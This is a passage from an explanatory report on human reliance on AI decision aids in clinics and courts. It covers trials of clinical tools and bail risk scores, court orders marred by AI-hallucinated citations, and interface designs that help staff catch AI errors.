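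Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the tool's effect on patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients but are not doctors, to work with or without it at 16 clinics. The officers saw 9,691 participating patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. ReachMD, a medical education site, reported that the tool nevertheless improved the quality of decisions and documentation and lowered antibiotic costs.

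Better decisions can easily leave such a result unchanged. Around 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, so the tool could help only the few whose clinician was about to make a mistake that mattered within two weeks. In an earlier study by members of the same team, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), clinicians fully removed a risk from their initial notes in 118 encounters (8%), but many of those patients would presumably have recovered anyway.

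The trial was also too small to show whether the tool prevents or causes treatment failures. If the groups were about equal in size, the difference amounts to roughly ten patients. A simple calculation, which ignores that patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, gives a plausible range from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with AI to 0.8 more. The tool could therefore be preventing a fifth of treatment failures or causing a substantial number. The medical reference service epocrates reported that detecting a modest benefit in this setting would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial is reassuring about large harms but provides little information about small ones.

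### Breast screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial reached that size, with about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-supported screening with the usual practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

In the AI group, the system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images for them to examine. Radiologists still decided which women to call back for further tests, so the system advised on the diagnosis. But its score determined whether a second radiologist would read the mammogram, and nobody had to approve that step. Judged by what happens when nobody intervenes, the system acted as an agent in assigning radiologists.

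This arrangement could have gone wrong in the way the laboratory studies suggest. A radiologist who knows that the system rated a mammogram as low-risk might look less carefully, and there is no second reader to catch what they miss. The missed cancers would then turn up as *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
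| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers and no more false alarms. Earlier results from the same trial showed that radiologists had to do 44% fewer readings. The difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant, and the figures are compatible with a range from about 35% fewer to 18% more. Even so, if low scores had made radiologists seriously careless, interval cancers should have risen noticeably.

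The improvement from 73.8% to 80.5% is hard to interpret because screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next round of screening would probably have found some of the other 65, and finding them early may help. Others may have grown too slowly to ever cause trouble, and treating those does harm. All 65 raise the percentage, whether or not finding them helped. Later screening rounds should help to separate these possibilities, but learning whether fewer women die would take longer still.

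### Why both kinds of result can be right

An experimenter who plants errors decides how common they are, but in an ordinary clinic their frequency depends on the system and its patients. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians working without heatmaps gained 2.9 points from the ordinary model and lost 11.3 from the biased one. If they reacted the same way however often the biased predictions appeared, their average gain or loss would depend on how common those predictions were.

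| Share of predictions that are biased | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in the experiment | −4.2 points |
| 20% | About 0 |
| 5% | +2.2 points |

Clinicians are equally suggestible in every row, but the system does harm in the first row and good in the last. In practice, clinicians might be less alert when errors are rare, which would lower the break-even point. Some errors also hurt patients far more than others.

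Experiments with planted errors show how far an answer can sway clinicians who have reason to reject it, and so how much protection clinicians offer when the system fails. They can't show whether patients are worse off overall. Trials of patient outcomes measure that directly, but they reveal little about how the system's answers influence clinicians. The Kenyan result on treatment failure, taken alone, is consistent with clinicians ignoring the tool or with its good and bad advice cancelling out. The Swedish trial can't separate the effect of the marks on the images from the effect of sending the riskiest mammograms to two readers.

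An average over thousands of patients can also hide harm to a few. A model that overdiagnoses pneumonia in people over 80 could raise a hospital's overall accuracy if most of its patients are younger, while the oldest patients get the wrong treatment. Researchers would notice this only if they reported results for that group separately, and the group may be too small for a clear answer.

A trial's result is also specific to the system, staff and patients that took part. If a screening clinic replaces its scanners and the AI begins to miss a certain type of tumour, the Swedish figures no longer describe that clinic. To find out beforehand how often its radiologists would catch such a miss, the clinic can plant test cases, such as old mammograms with known cancers and falsely low AI scores.

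## What happens in courts

Few of a judge's decisions have a known right answer, unlike the old mammograms a clinic can use to test its staff. Researchers have therefore mostly compared what judges do with and without software, mainly risk scores, which judges often disregard. Some judges now also receive text drafted with AI, and much of the evidence about that comes from court orders that contained serious errors.

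### From a criminal record to a recommendation

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. In dozens of US jurisdictions, the judge receives the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It rates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date and to be arrested for a new crime, each on a scale from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a violent crime. It uses the defendant's age and eight items from their criminal history, but not their race or gender.

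Anyone can do the scoring by hand. For missed court dates, the published guide gives one point for a charge already pending, one for an earlier conviction, two for a single missed date in the past two years or four for more than one, and one for an older missed date. A defendant with a pending charge, a conviction and one recent missed date has four of seven possible points, which the guide converts to a score of 4 out of 6. A second recent missed date would raise the score to 5.

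Each jurisdiction then uses its own framework to convert the scores into a recommendation, such as release on a promise to return, monitoring or cash bail. The framework reflects local views about how much risk justifies bail, so two people with identical records can get different recommendations in neighbouring counties. The judge receives a printout with the scores, the facts behind them and the recommendation, and may follow, modify or ignore the recommendation.

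Scores of this kind are moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of accuracy. This means that, given one defendant who went on to offend or miss court and one who didn't, such a tool would rate the first as riskier 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A judge therefore has good reason to consider the score without treating it as decisive.

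### A trial in Wisconsin

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of such scores with real judges and defendants. The trial ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. A clerk numbered cases as they came in, and the judge received the PSA printout only if the last digit was even. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job and family.

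The early results cover 1,891 cases, which the researchers followed for a year. A signature bond lets the defendant leave on a written promise to return, without paying anything.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |

The PSA made almost no difference overall, although a trial of this size can't rule out a change of about four percentage points either way in the use of signature bonds. Opposite changes in different groups can also average out to nearly zero. Women received signature bonds in 84% of cases with the PSA and 79% without it, while men received them in 72% with it and 74% without it. In a fuller analysis, Imai and colleagues found evidence that the PSA led to more lenient decisions for women at every level of risk and stricter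 ones for men it rated as risky. They call this evidence only suggestive, and the data were preliminary.

### A larger trial in Utah

A second trial, in four Utah counties, had different results. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 first arrests, again with the PSA provided at random. Judges made their first bail decision from a file, without a hearing. The file contained the charges, the officer's sworn account and, for about half the defendants, the PSA. Judges could also search for criminal records online.

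These judges were much harsher than the PSA. It recommended release without cash bail for about two thirds of defendants, and the judges rejected most of those recommendations. The published table gives each combination of recommendation and decision as a share of all cases, so calculating how often judges followed each kind of recommendation means dividing by the share of cases that received it.

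| PSA's recommendation | Released without cash bail, judge not shown the PSA | Released without cash bail, judge shown the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 20% | 28% |
| Something stricter | 15% | 16% |
| All cases | 18% | 24% |

Seeing a recommendation to release someone made judges more likely to do so. The overall increase of about five percentage points is too large to be chance, and amounts to roughly 255 more people released without cash bail. Judges still kept the power to decide, and those who saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) rejected 72% of its recommendations for release.

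The extra releases did not clearly lead to more crime. Within two years, the police had arrested or cited about 16% of defendants in the group without the PSA and 17% in the group with it. That gap could easily be due to chance, and the plausible range runs from slightly fewer arrests with the PSA to about two percentage points more. If the true difference is near the middle of that range, using the PSA spared a few hundred people cash bail but slightly increased crime, and people will disagree about whether that tradeoff is worthwhile.

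The PSA mattered more in Utah, possibly because judges there heard from nobody, so the score was a larger part of what they knew. They also had more room to become lenient, since they released fewer than one in five defendants without the PSA, whereas in Dane County about three in four already received signature bonds. The trials can't separate these explanations, but they show that a court can't assume a score will have the same influence on its judges as it had elsewhere. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

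### Why an override can be right when the score is accurate

A risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released. The judge has to decide whether bail or detention would make enough of a difference to justify it, which is another matter. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups:

- Safe: the defendant would not be rearrested whatever the judge decides.
- Preventable: the defendant would be rearrested only if released without cash bail.
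- Backlash: the defendant would be rearrested only if the judge imposes cash bail.
- Hopeless: the defendant would be rearrested either way.

Suppose two defendants each have a 30% risk of rearrest if released without bail. Cash bail would cut the first one's risk to 10%, because he would avoid certain friends so as not to lose the money. The second couldn't pay, would lose his job while in jail, and would have a 40% risk once he got out. A perfectly accurate risk score would be the same for both, but a judge who knew these facts would have grounds to treat them differently.

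Nobody can observe which group a defendant belongs to, since each defendant experiences only one decision. To compare decisions, Imai and his co-authors assume that once they account for everything the judge saw, the choice between bail and release is unrelated to how the defendant would have behaved. This assumption is easier to defend in Utah than in most courts because the researchers obtained the files the judges read. Where judges also hear from the defendant, they may react to something that isn't in any dataset.

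A court can count how often judges depart from a recommendation, but it usually can't tell whether a particular departure was correct, so it can't calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) or relative self-reliance (RSR).

### Who benefits from overrides

Judges may have information that a score lacks, such as a defendant's remorse. They may also react to a defendant's manner or to their own tiredness, which predict little. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used differences between bail judges to estimate which effect was stronger. They found that 90% of the judges in their sample did worse than the algorithm when overriding it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

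The result is discouraging for anyone who relies on overrides as a safeguard, but it doesn't justify removing the judge. The comparison covers how well judges predicted pretrial misconduct, and a judge might override a score for another legitimate reason, such as a defendant's sick child. The comparison also suggests that some judges are skilled at overriding scores and that this skill varies widely among judges, so a court's average is a poor guide to any particular courtroom.

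Judges can also override risk tools unevenly by race. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) summarises Albright's study of Kentucky, which had introduced a pretrial risk tool as a bail reform. Judges disregarded recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The reform widened the racial gap in releases without increasing the total number of releases. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges using a risk tool at sentencing gave Black defendants harsher sentences than other defendants with the same score.

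An overall override rate would not show this kind of selective reliance. Suppose a tool recommends release for 200 people, half of them Black and half white, and judges refuse to release 60 of them. The override rate is 30% whether the judges refused 30 people in each group or 45 in one and 15 in the other. A court needs to count overrides separately by group, and also by direction, because refusing to release someone and refusing to detain them have very different consequences.

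Human discretion can also make outcomes fairer. The Virginia tool would have led to longer sentences for young people if judges had followed it, but they systematically departed from it. Pruss also cites a study of child-neglect screening in Pennsylvania, in which staff reduced a racial disparity in an algorithm's recommendations by considering each family's circumstances more broadly. People who override a system can correct its bias or add their own, and only the pattern across many cases shows which is happening.

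### A tool that judges ignored

Judges may also ignore a system. Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing tool in 2020 to help judges identify people who might suit an alternative to a standard sentence. Pruss interviewed 15 of the state's criminal court judges and found that they overwhelmingly ignored the tool. Some called it "useless" or "a non-thing". The state's sentencing commission found in an initial analysis that the tool had not affected sentences.

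General distrust of algorithms does not explain this, because even judges who strongly supported risk assessment disliked this tool. After years of public criticism, the commission had removed the most controversial parts, including the score. For a defendant at low or high risk, the judge saw only the words "Additional Information", which meant that a background report might be worth ordering. Judges could not tell from the message whether the risk was low or high. Some counties ordered these reports routinely and others rarely did, and judges had not been well informed about the tool.

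Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to an interview, and they were probably more familiar with risk tools than most. Their neglect of the tool is more striking for that reason, since less interested judges would presumably have used it even less. The tool had limited influence, but Pruss suggests that it may have added work for probation staff and kept some defendants in jail longer before their cases finished, so a system may do some harm even when judges ignore it.

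### State v. Loomis: a score may inform a sentence

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered how much weight a judge may give a risk score at sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also been the driver in a shooting, which he denied. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned that rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret, and that a prediction based on groups of people violated his right to an individual sentence.

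The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence and had said it would have been the same without COMPAS. But the court limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may consider a score when deciding, for example, whether someone can safely serve a sentence in the community, but the score may not determine whether the person goes to prison or for how long. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing COMPAS scores must warn judges about the tool's limitations, including its secrecy and concerns that it may rate too many minority defendants as high risk.

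It is hard to distinguish a risk score that informs a sentence from one that determines it. If all the other considerations leave a judge evenly torn between prison and probation, a high score can tip the decision toward prison. The score is only one of many factors, but without it the defendant would have received probation. The judge can still truthfully list reasons for prison that are independent of the score.

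The Wisconsin court's approach is to look for independent judgment in the reasons a judge gives in a single case. The CJEU in SCHUFA looked instead at what usually happens to people with low scores. A pattern across cases is harder to disguise, but an individual defendant can rarely obtain evidence of one. Written reasons give the defendant something to appeal against, but they are much weaker evidence of a judge's own thinking if AI can write them too.

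### An order with invented plaintiffs

In 2025 Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. Teachers, students, parents and organisations sued, arguing that it violated their constitutional rights. On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge with almost 40 years on the bench, issued a temporary restraining order, which blocked the law while the court considered the case further.

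Much of what the order described did not exist. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, lists what the appeals court later found:

- It named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, including the Mississippi Library Association.
- It named two officials as defendants whom nobody had sued in those roles.
- It stated, without evidence, that three universities had already cancelled programmes because of the law.
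- It quoted four phrases from the law, including "critical race theory", that the law does not contain.
- It cited sworn statements from four people who do not appear in the record and may not exist.

The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later. On 23 July the court replaced the order on its public docket (the official list of filings in a case) with a corrected version dated 20 July. The state asked the court to restore the original to the record, but Wingate refused. According to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*, he relied on his power to correct clerical mistakes.

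The corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 decision by another federal appeals court. In July 2025, a report carried by News From The States said the news outlet Mississippi Today had searched for the case and couldn't find it. The citation stayed in the order. In August, Wingate replaced the temporary order with a preliminary injunction, which can last until the end of a lawsuit. The injunction incorporated the corrected order by reference, according to a passage of the appeals court's opinion quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026).

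### The judge's explanation

In October 2025, after the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee asked about AI, Wingate (2025) wrote to the federal courts' administrative office. He explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool that searches the web and writes answers, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several reviews, including a citation check, but someone had docketed this early draft before any review. Wingate called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight".

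He also wrote that he had called the mistakes clerical because they came from failing to confirm information and were not errors in the core legal reasoning or the final judgment. In future, a second law clerk would review every draft independently, and staff would attach a printed copy of each cited case.

If Wingate is right that the errors did not affect his judgment, Perplexity had little influence on who won. But then the facts published in the order had little to do with the actual grounds for the decision. The explanation also covers only the first order, not how the nonexistent case remained in the version the court issued to remove errors.

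### The Fifth Circuit's ruling

On 22 October 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to a different judge. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the court cited "extraordinarily grave errors". The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it did not sanction Wingate.

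The panel might well have overturned the injunction even if the order had contained no invented facts, because it also held that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents and accepted the plaintiffs' claims with hardly any analysis. It attributed the poor legal reasoning to the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", which shows how hard it is to tell from a finished order whether the judge or the AI did the reasoning.

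The reassignment depended more directly on the fabrications. In passages reproduced by The National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), the panel noted that Wingate had cut the false material without explaining why the order should stand without it. It thought a judge embarrassed in this way would be tempted to prove that his first view had been right. This was a prediction about human nature, made without direct evidence of Wingate's motives. Two of the three judges joined this reasoning. The third agreed with the outcome but joined only the opinion's final paragraph.

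The original order stood for three days, but it still had consequences fifteen months later, when the plaintiffs lost their injunction and both sides had to prepare to argue before a new judge. The panel knew exactly what the original had said only because the state had attached a copy to another filing, and it called itself "lucky" to have it. An investigator tracing the consequences of an AI system's answer would have the same difficulty if the deployer overwrote each mistaken answer.

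### Other orders with false citations

Neals (2025), a federal judge in New Jersey, described a similar failure in a lawsuit by CorMedix investors. Without telling anyone, a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, which the judge's chambers and the law school both prohibited. Someone then entered an early draft of the decision on the docket by mistake on 30 June 2025. Neals withdrew it after a defence lawyer reported errors in July.

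Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an Oklahoma state judge drafted an order citing two cases that do not exist, and that he told an investigator he had used ChatGPT. The judge did the research himself, so better supervision of staff would not have prevented the error.

Hannah Payne asked for a new trial after being sentenced to life plus 13 years in a Georgia murder case. An assistant district attorney used AI-generated citations without checking them, first in a brief and then in a proposed order, a draft that a lawyer writes for the judge to sign. The trial judge adopted an order based largely on that draft. The order contained at least five citations to nonexistent cases and five more to cases that did not support the point, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed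 Order* (2026).

The Georgia Supreme Court vacated the order in May 2026 and told the trial court to write a new one without fake cases. The court also suspended the prosecutor from practising before it and urged trial courts to review proposed orders carefully, since the lawyers may have used AI (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Georgia High Court Admonishes D.A.’s Office, Over “Vehement” Dissent*, 2026). A judge can therefore rely on an answer-only system without knowing that anyone used one.

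### How many judges use AI

In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges from a study population of 1,738 for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), and 112 responded. Of the respondents, more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most common purpose was legal research, which 30% reported.

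Very few judges said they used AI for the tasks that went wrong in Mississippi. Of the 110 who answered the question, two (1.8%) said they used it to draft documents filed in cases, and two said they used it to make decisions. If the respondents were typical, about 30 judges in the whole group would be using AI to draft filed documents, but with so few positive answers, the true number could be anywhere from a handful to about 110.

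The survey probably misses some use. Judges with strong views on AI may have been more or less likely to respond, and some may not have wanted to admit using it. Fifteen judges who said they didn't use AI in their work also reported using a specific tool at least rarely. Most importantly, judges can report only the use they know about. They reported somewhat more use by their staff than by themselves, but a few said they didn't know what their staff did. Before the error was discovered, Neals would presumably have answered that nobody in his chambers used AI for research.

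The survey also shows that the same tool can be harmless when somebody checks its answers. One judge's law clerk wrote a memo herself, then asked an AI tool the same question out of curiosity. Of the 11 cases it cited, 10 were fake. She could recognise them because she had already done the research, and someone who starts from an AI draft lacks that independent knowledge.

### Whether a draft hides the choice

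A score seems to leave the judge a more visible choice than a draft order does. After reading "4 out of 6", a judge still has to decide about bail. If the system drafts a complete order, with facts, precedents and a conclusion, the judge only has to sign it, and rejecting it may mean writing another one.

Utah judges rejected most recommendations for release even though their files contained little information. In Georgia, by contrast, the prosecutor's draft was 37 pages and the final order was 33, so someone had evidently edited it, but the fake cases remained. The false citation in Mississippi also remained after a deliberate correction. Apparently, the people who revised these texts didn't check whether the cited authorities existed.

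But the comparison is unfair. The Utah figures include every eligible case, whereas the draft orders came to light because they contained errors. Nobody counted the AI drafts that judges rewrote or threw away. The original Mississippi order and the New Jersey opinion are also poor evidence of how judges respond to drafts, because by the judges' own accounts both were issued without the review at which a judge would have responded. They do show that a draft can take effect through a filing mistake, which could hardly happen with a bare score because a score doesn't look like an order.

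A fake citation is also weaker evidence of a system's effect on results than an override, where the judge changes the result by rejecting a recommendation. A fake case left in an order shows that somebody failed to check a detail, but the judge may have decided who should win before anyone started drafting. The draft would then have shaped only the stated reasons. Those reasons still matter because the losing side appeals against them and later courts may follow them.

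The risk is not unique to AI, since law clerks and lawyers were drafting orders for judges long before chatbots existed. But with AI, a draft can look thoroughly researched when nobody has read the cases it cites. A reader used to clerks' work may assume from the citations that somebody has.

Scores can hide choices too. The PSA's recommendation already includes a county's decision about how much risk is acceptable, and a judge who looks only at the final line may not notice it. So the hypothesis is plausible, but the cases show only that AI-written text can enter a court order without anyone having checked it, not that drafts change who wins more than scores do.

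### Evidence that would settle it

An experiment could test the hypothesis directly. Researchers would give judges the same closely balanced case file and randomly assign each judge to one of four groups. The first group would see a one-line AI recommendation for the plaintiff, and the second would see one for the defendant. The third would see a full draft order for the plaintiff, and the fourth would see one for the defendant. The researchers would then compare how often each group ruled for the plaintiff.

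Suppose 55% of judges rule for the plaintiff after a recommendation in the plaintiff's favour and 45% after one for the defendant, a gap of 10 percentage points. If the figures with full drafts are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 points, and drafts are far more influential than recommendations. About 350 decisions, divided equally among the four groups, would usually be enough to detect this 30-point difference between the gaps. If the two gaps were similar, the hypothesis would be wrong, at least for that kind of case.

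The researchers could tell some judges that a law clerk wrote the same draft, to test whether AI authorship makes a difference. They could also plant different kinds of errors. A fake case is easy to catch by looking it up. A draft that cites only real cases but leaves out the defendant's best argument would be a harder test, and probably a more important one, since better AI tools should invent fewer cases but may still leave things out.

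Courts could also use their ordinary work to study whether judges defer to drafts, by keeping every version of an order and counting how often the result changes between the first draft and the last. A low count would not prove deference, because a clerk often knows which way the judge is leaning before starting to write. To tell whether the draft influenced the judge, the court would need a note of the judge's tentative ruling, written before the draft.

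## Designing the decision step so that people can disagree

A judge who writes down a tentative ruling before reading a draft order may be less influenced by the draft. Without changing the model, a deployer can choose what staff ask the system, when they see the answer, what appears beside it, and how much time and freedom they have to reject it.

### Which questions to ask

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom preferred questions whose answers people can check independently and whose consequences they can reverse. This often means replacing a broad question with a narrower one.

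Suppose a doctor treating a chest infection is considering amoxicillin. The doctor could ask the system, "Which allergies and current medicines in this patient's record conflict with amoxicillin, and where does the record list them?" The doctor can then open each entry in seconds and look up the conflict in a drug reference. This is better than asking which antibiotic to prescribe, because the doctor would then have to trust a judgment that combines dozens of facts. If the system raises a false alarm, the doctor can choose another antibiotic and switch back later. A missed allergy may cause irreversible harm, so the doctor should still ask the patient about allergies before the first dose.

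In a bail case, a judge can't check a forecast that the defendant will miss court. The judge could instead ask the system, "Which court dates has this defendant missed in the past two years, and does the docket give a reason?" A clerk can compare each date with the docket, and may find that the defendant was in hospital. Whether a mistake is reversible depends on how the court uses the answer. A mistake does very little harm if the court is only deciding who gets text-message reminders, but the court can't undo days someone has already spent in jail.

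Asking only narrow questions means getting less help from the system. Most of the bail judges that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, so a court that asks only for facts may lose useful predictions. Staff can also check the missed dates on a list more easily than they can notice one that the list leaves out. If they find the narrow questions unhelpful, they may start asking another chatbot the broad question, and the deployer will have no record of the answer.

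### When to show the answer

Many systems show their recommendation as soon as someone opens the file. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. An official sees the system's assessment and presses one button to confirm it or another to change it, without ever having to state an independent view. In two experiments modelled on this procedure, people judged defendants' guilt from witness testimony. Wrong AI assessments made their judgments less accurate, particularly when they saw the assessment before making their own judgment.

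Making people decide first is one kind of *cognitive forcing*, a design that interrupts quick acceptance so that people think about the case. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three kinds. In an online study, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click to request the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient.

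| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people with no AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that forcing made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right (about 67%, compared with 72% without forcing). Forcing therefore makes the most sense when following a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. The three designs' results did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second delay.

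People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A deployer that chooses the version its staff prefer may therefore pick the one that protects least against the AI's mistakes. However, the average difference in preference between the forcing designs and the others was small and not statistically significant, so dislike need not prevent deployers from using the forcing designs.

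Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and her co-authors also found smaller average benefits for such people. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give language models, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

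### First opinion or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors answered first, using conventional resources such as medical websites, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers. The AI also compared the two opinions and criticised each diagnosis.

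| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% | |
| AI as second opinion | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI as first opinion | 85% | 631 seconds |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, with a plausible range of about 1 to 16. The researchers planted no errors and the AI alone scored nearly 90%, so doctors who moved towards its answer usually improved. The result suggests that doctors make better use of good advice when they see it before deciding, but the trial can't show which order better protects patients from bad advice.

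The second opinion was also less independent than it looked. When doctors pasted their answers into the system along with the case, the AI's diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen a doctor's answers. The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's view, but the instruction alone did not keep the opinions separate, as Lopez and colleagues also found.

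Software can solve this problem by sending the model the case without the doctor's answer and hiding the model's answer until the doctor has recorded their own. The doctor then gets an independent second opinion, and the deployer gets the doctor's initial answers, which it needs to calculate RAIR and RSR.

In the trial, deciding first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the procedure, the difference rose to 92 seconds and became significant. Even a minute may be too long in an emergency. In other settings, the design is failing if staff enter their first answers within seconds or give the same one in nearly every case. It is also failing if they never change a first answer, because they have stopped using the system's good advice.

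### Explanations and the cost of checking

An explanation can increase over-reliance because people may treat its presence as a sign of competence without evaluating what it says. Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which explanations that contained errors still made physicians more likely to agree with diagnoses. The heatmaps that Jabbour and colleagues tested did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

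Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 participants to learn when explanations help. According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. For example, checking that a route drawn through a maze reaches the exit is easier than solving the maze. A list of the factors behind a risk score doesn't give the reader a similarly easy way to check the score.

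People are more likely to check a recommendation if checking is quick. Suppose a benefits official believes that one recommendation in 20 is wrong and would spend 40 minutes to avoid one wrong decision. Checking a recommendation is then worth two minutes of the official's time on average, so the official will probably skip a 20-minute check but may do one that takes 30 seconds. If the system improves until only one recommendation in 200 is wrong, a check is worth 12 seconds, so people need quicker checks as a system gets better.

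An explanation should therefore lead the reader to evidence that could show the answer is wrong. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) summarises experiments on language models in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People were better at telling the two apart when they had a source to check or could spot an inconsistency. However, physicians using CORA often gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. For a claim about a patient, a link to the original laboratory report is better than a passage the system has selected, because the doctor can see what the passage leaves out.

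Linking each claim to its source takes development work, and following the links takes staff time. The deployer can check access logs to see whether anyone opens the links. A better test is to plant wrong answers, some with the explanation and some without, and compare how often staff reject them. If the explanation doesn't raise the rejection rate, it isn't helping staff catch mistakes, and if it lowers the rate, the deployer should remove it.

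### Confidence figures

A confidence figure should show people which answers need the most scrutiny. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment in which people calibrated their trust in a model better on a housing estimation task when they could see its confidence. Similar cues helped doctors in the follow-up to the Pakistani trial.

But people also respond to uninformative numbers. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a picture of a culprit with three faces that facial recognition software had supposedly found. The researchers assigned confidence scores to the faces at random, yet participants rated the high-scoring face as looking most like the culprit. The score changed how similar the faces seemed, so an honest second look would not have corrected the mistake. Police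 could reduce this risk by having an officer compare the faces before seeing any scores.

Before displaying confidence figures, a deployer should test them on its own closed cases. About 90% of the answers marked 90% confident should be right, including among groups that the system rarely sees. The test takes several hundred cases with known outcomes, and the deployer has to repeat it when the model or the caseload changes. Even accurate figures can be harmful if staff stop checking answers above some threshold, because about one in ten of the answers marked 90% will be wrong. The deployer can test for this by planting wrong answers with high displayed confidence.

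### Time and caseload

None of these designs gives people time to use them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. In their example of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, the oversight arrangement includes how much time is allotted for reviewing the output, who reviews it, and how they reach a senior radiologist.

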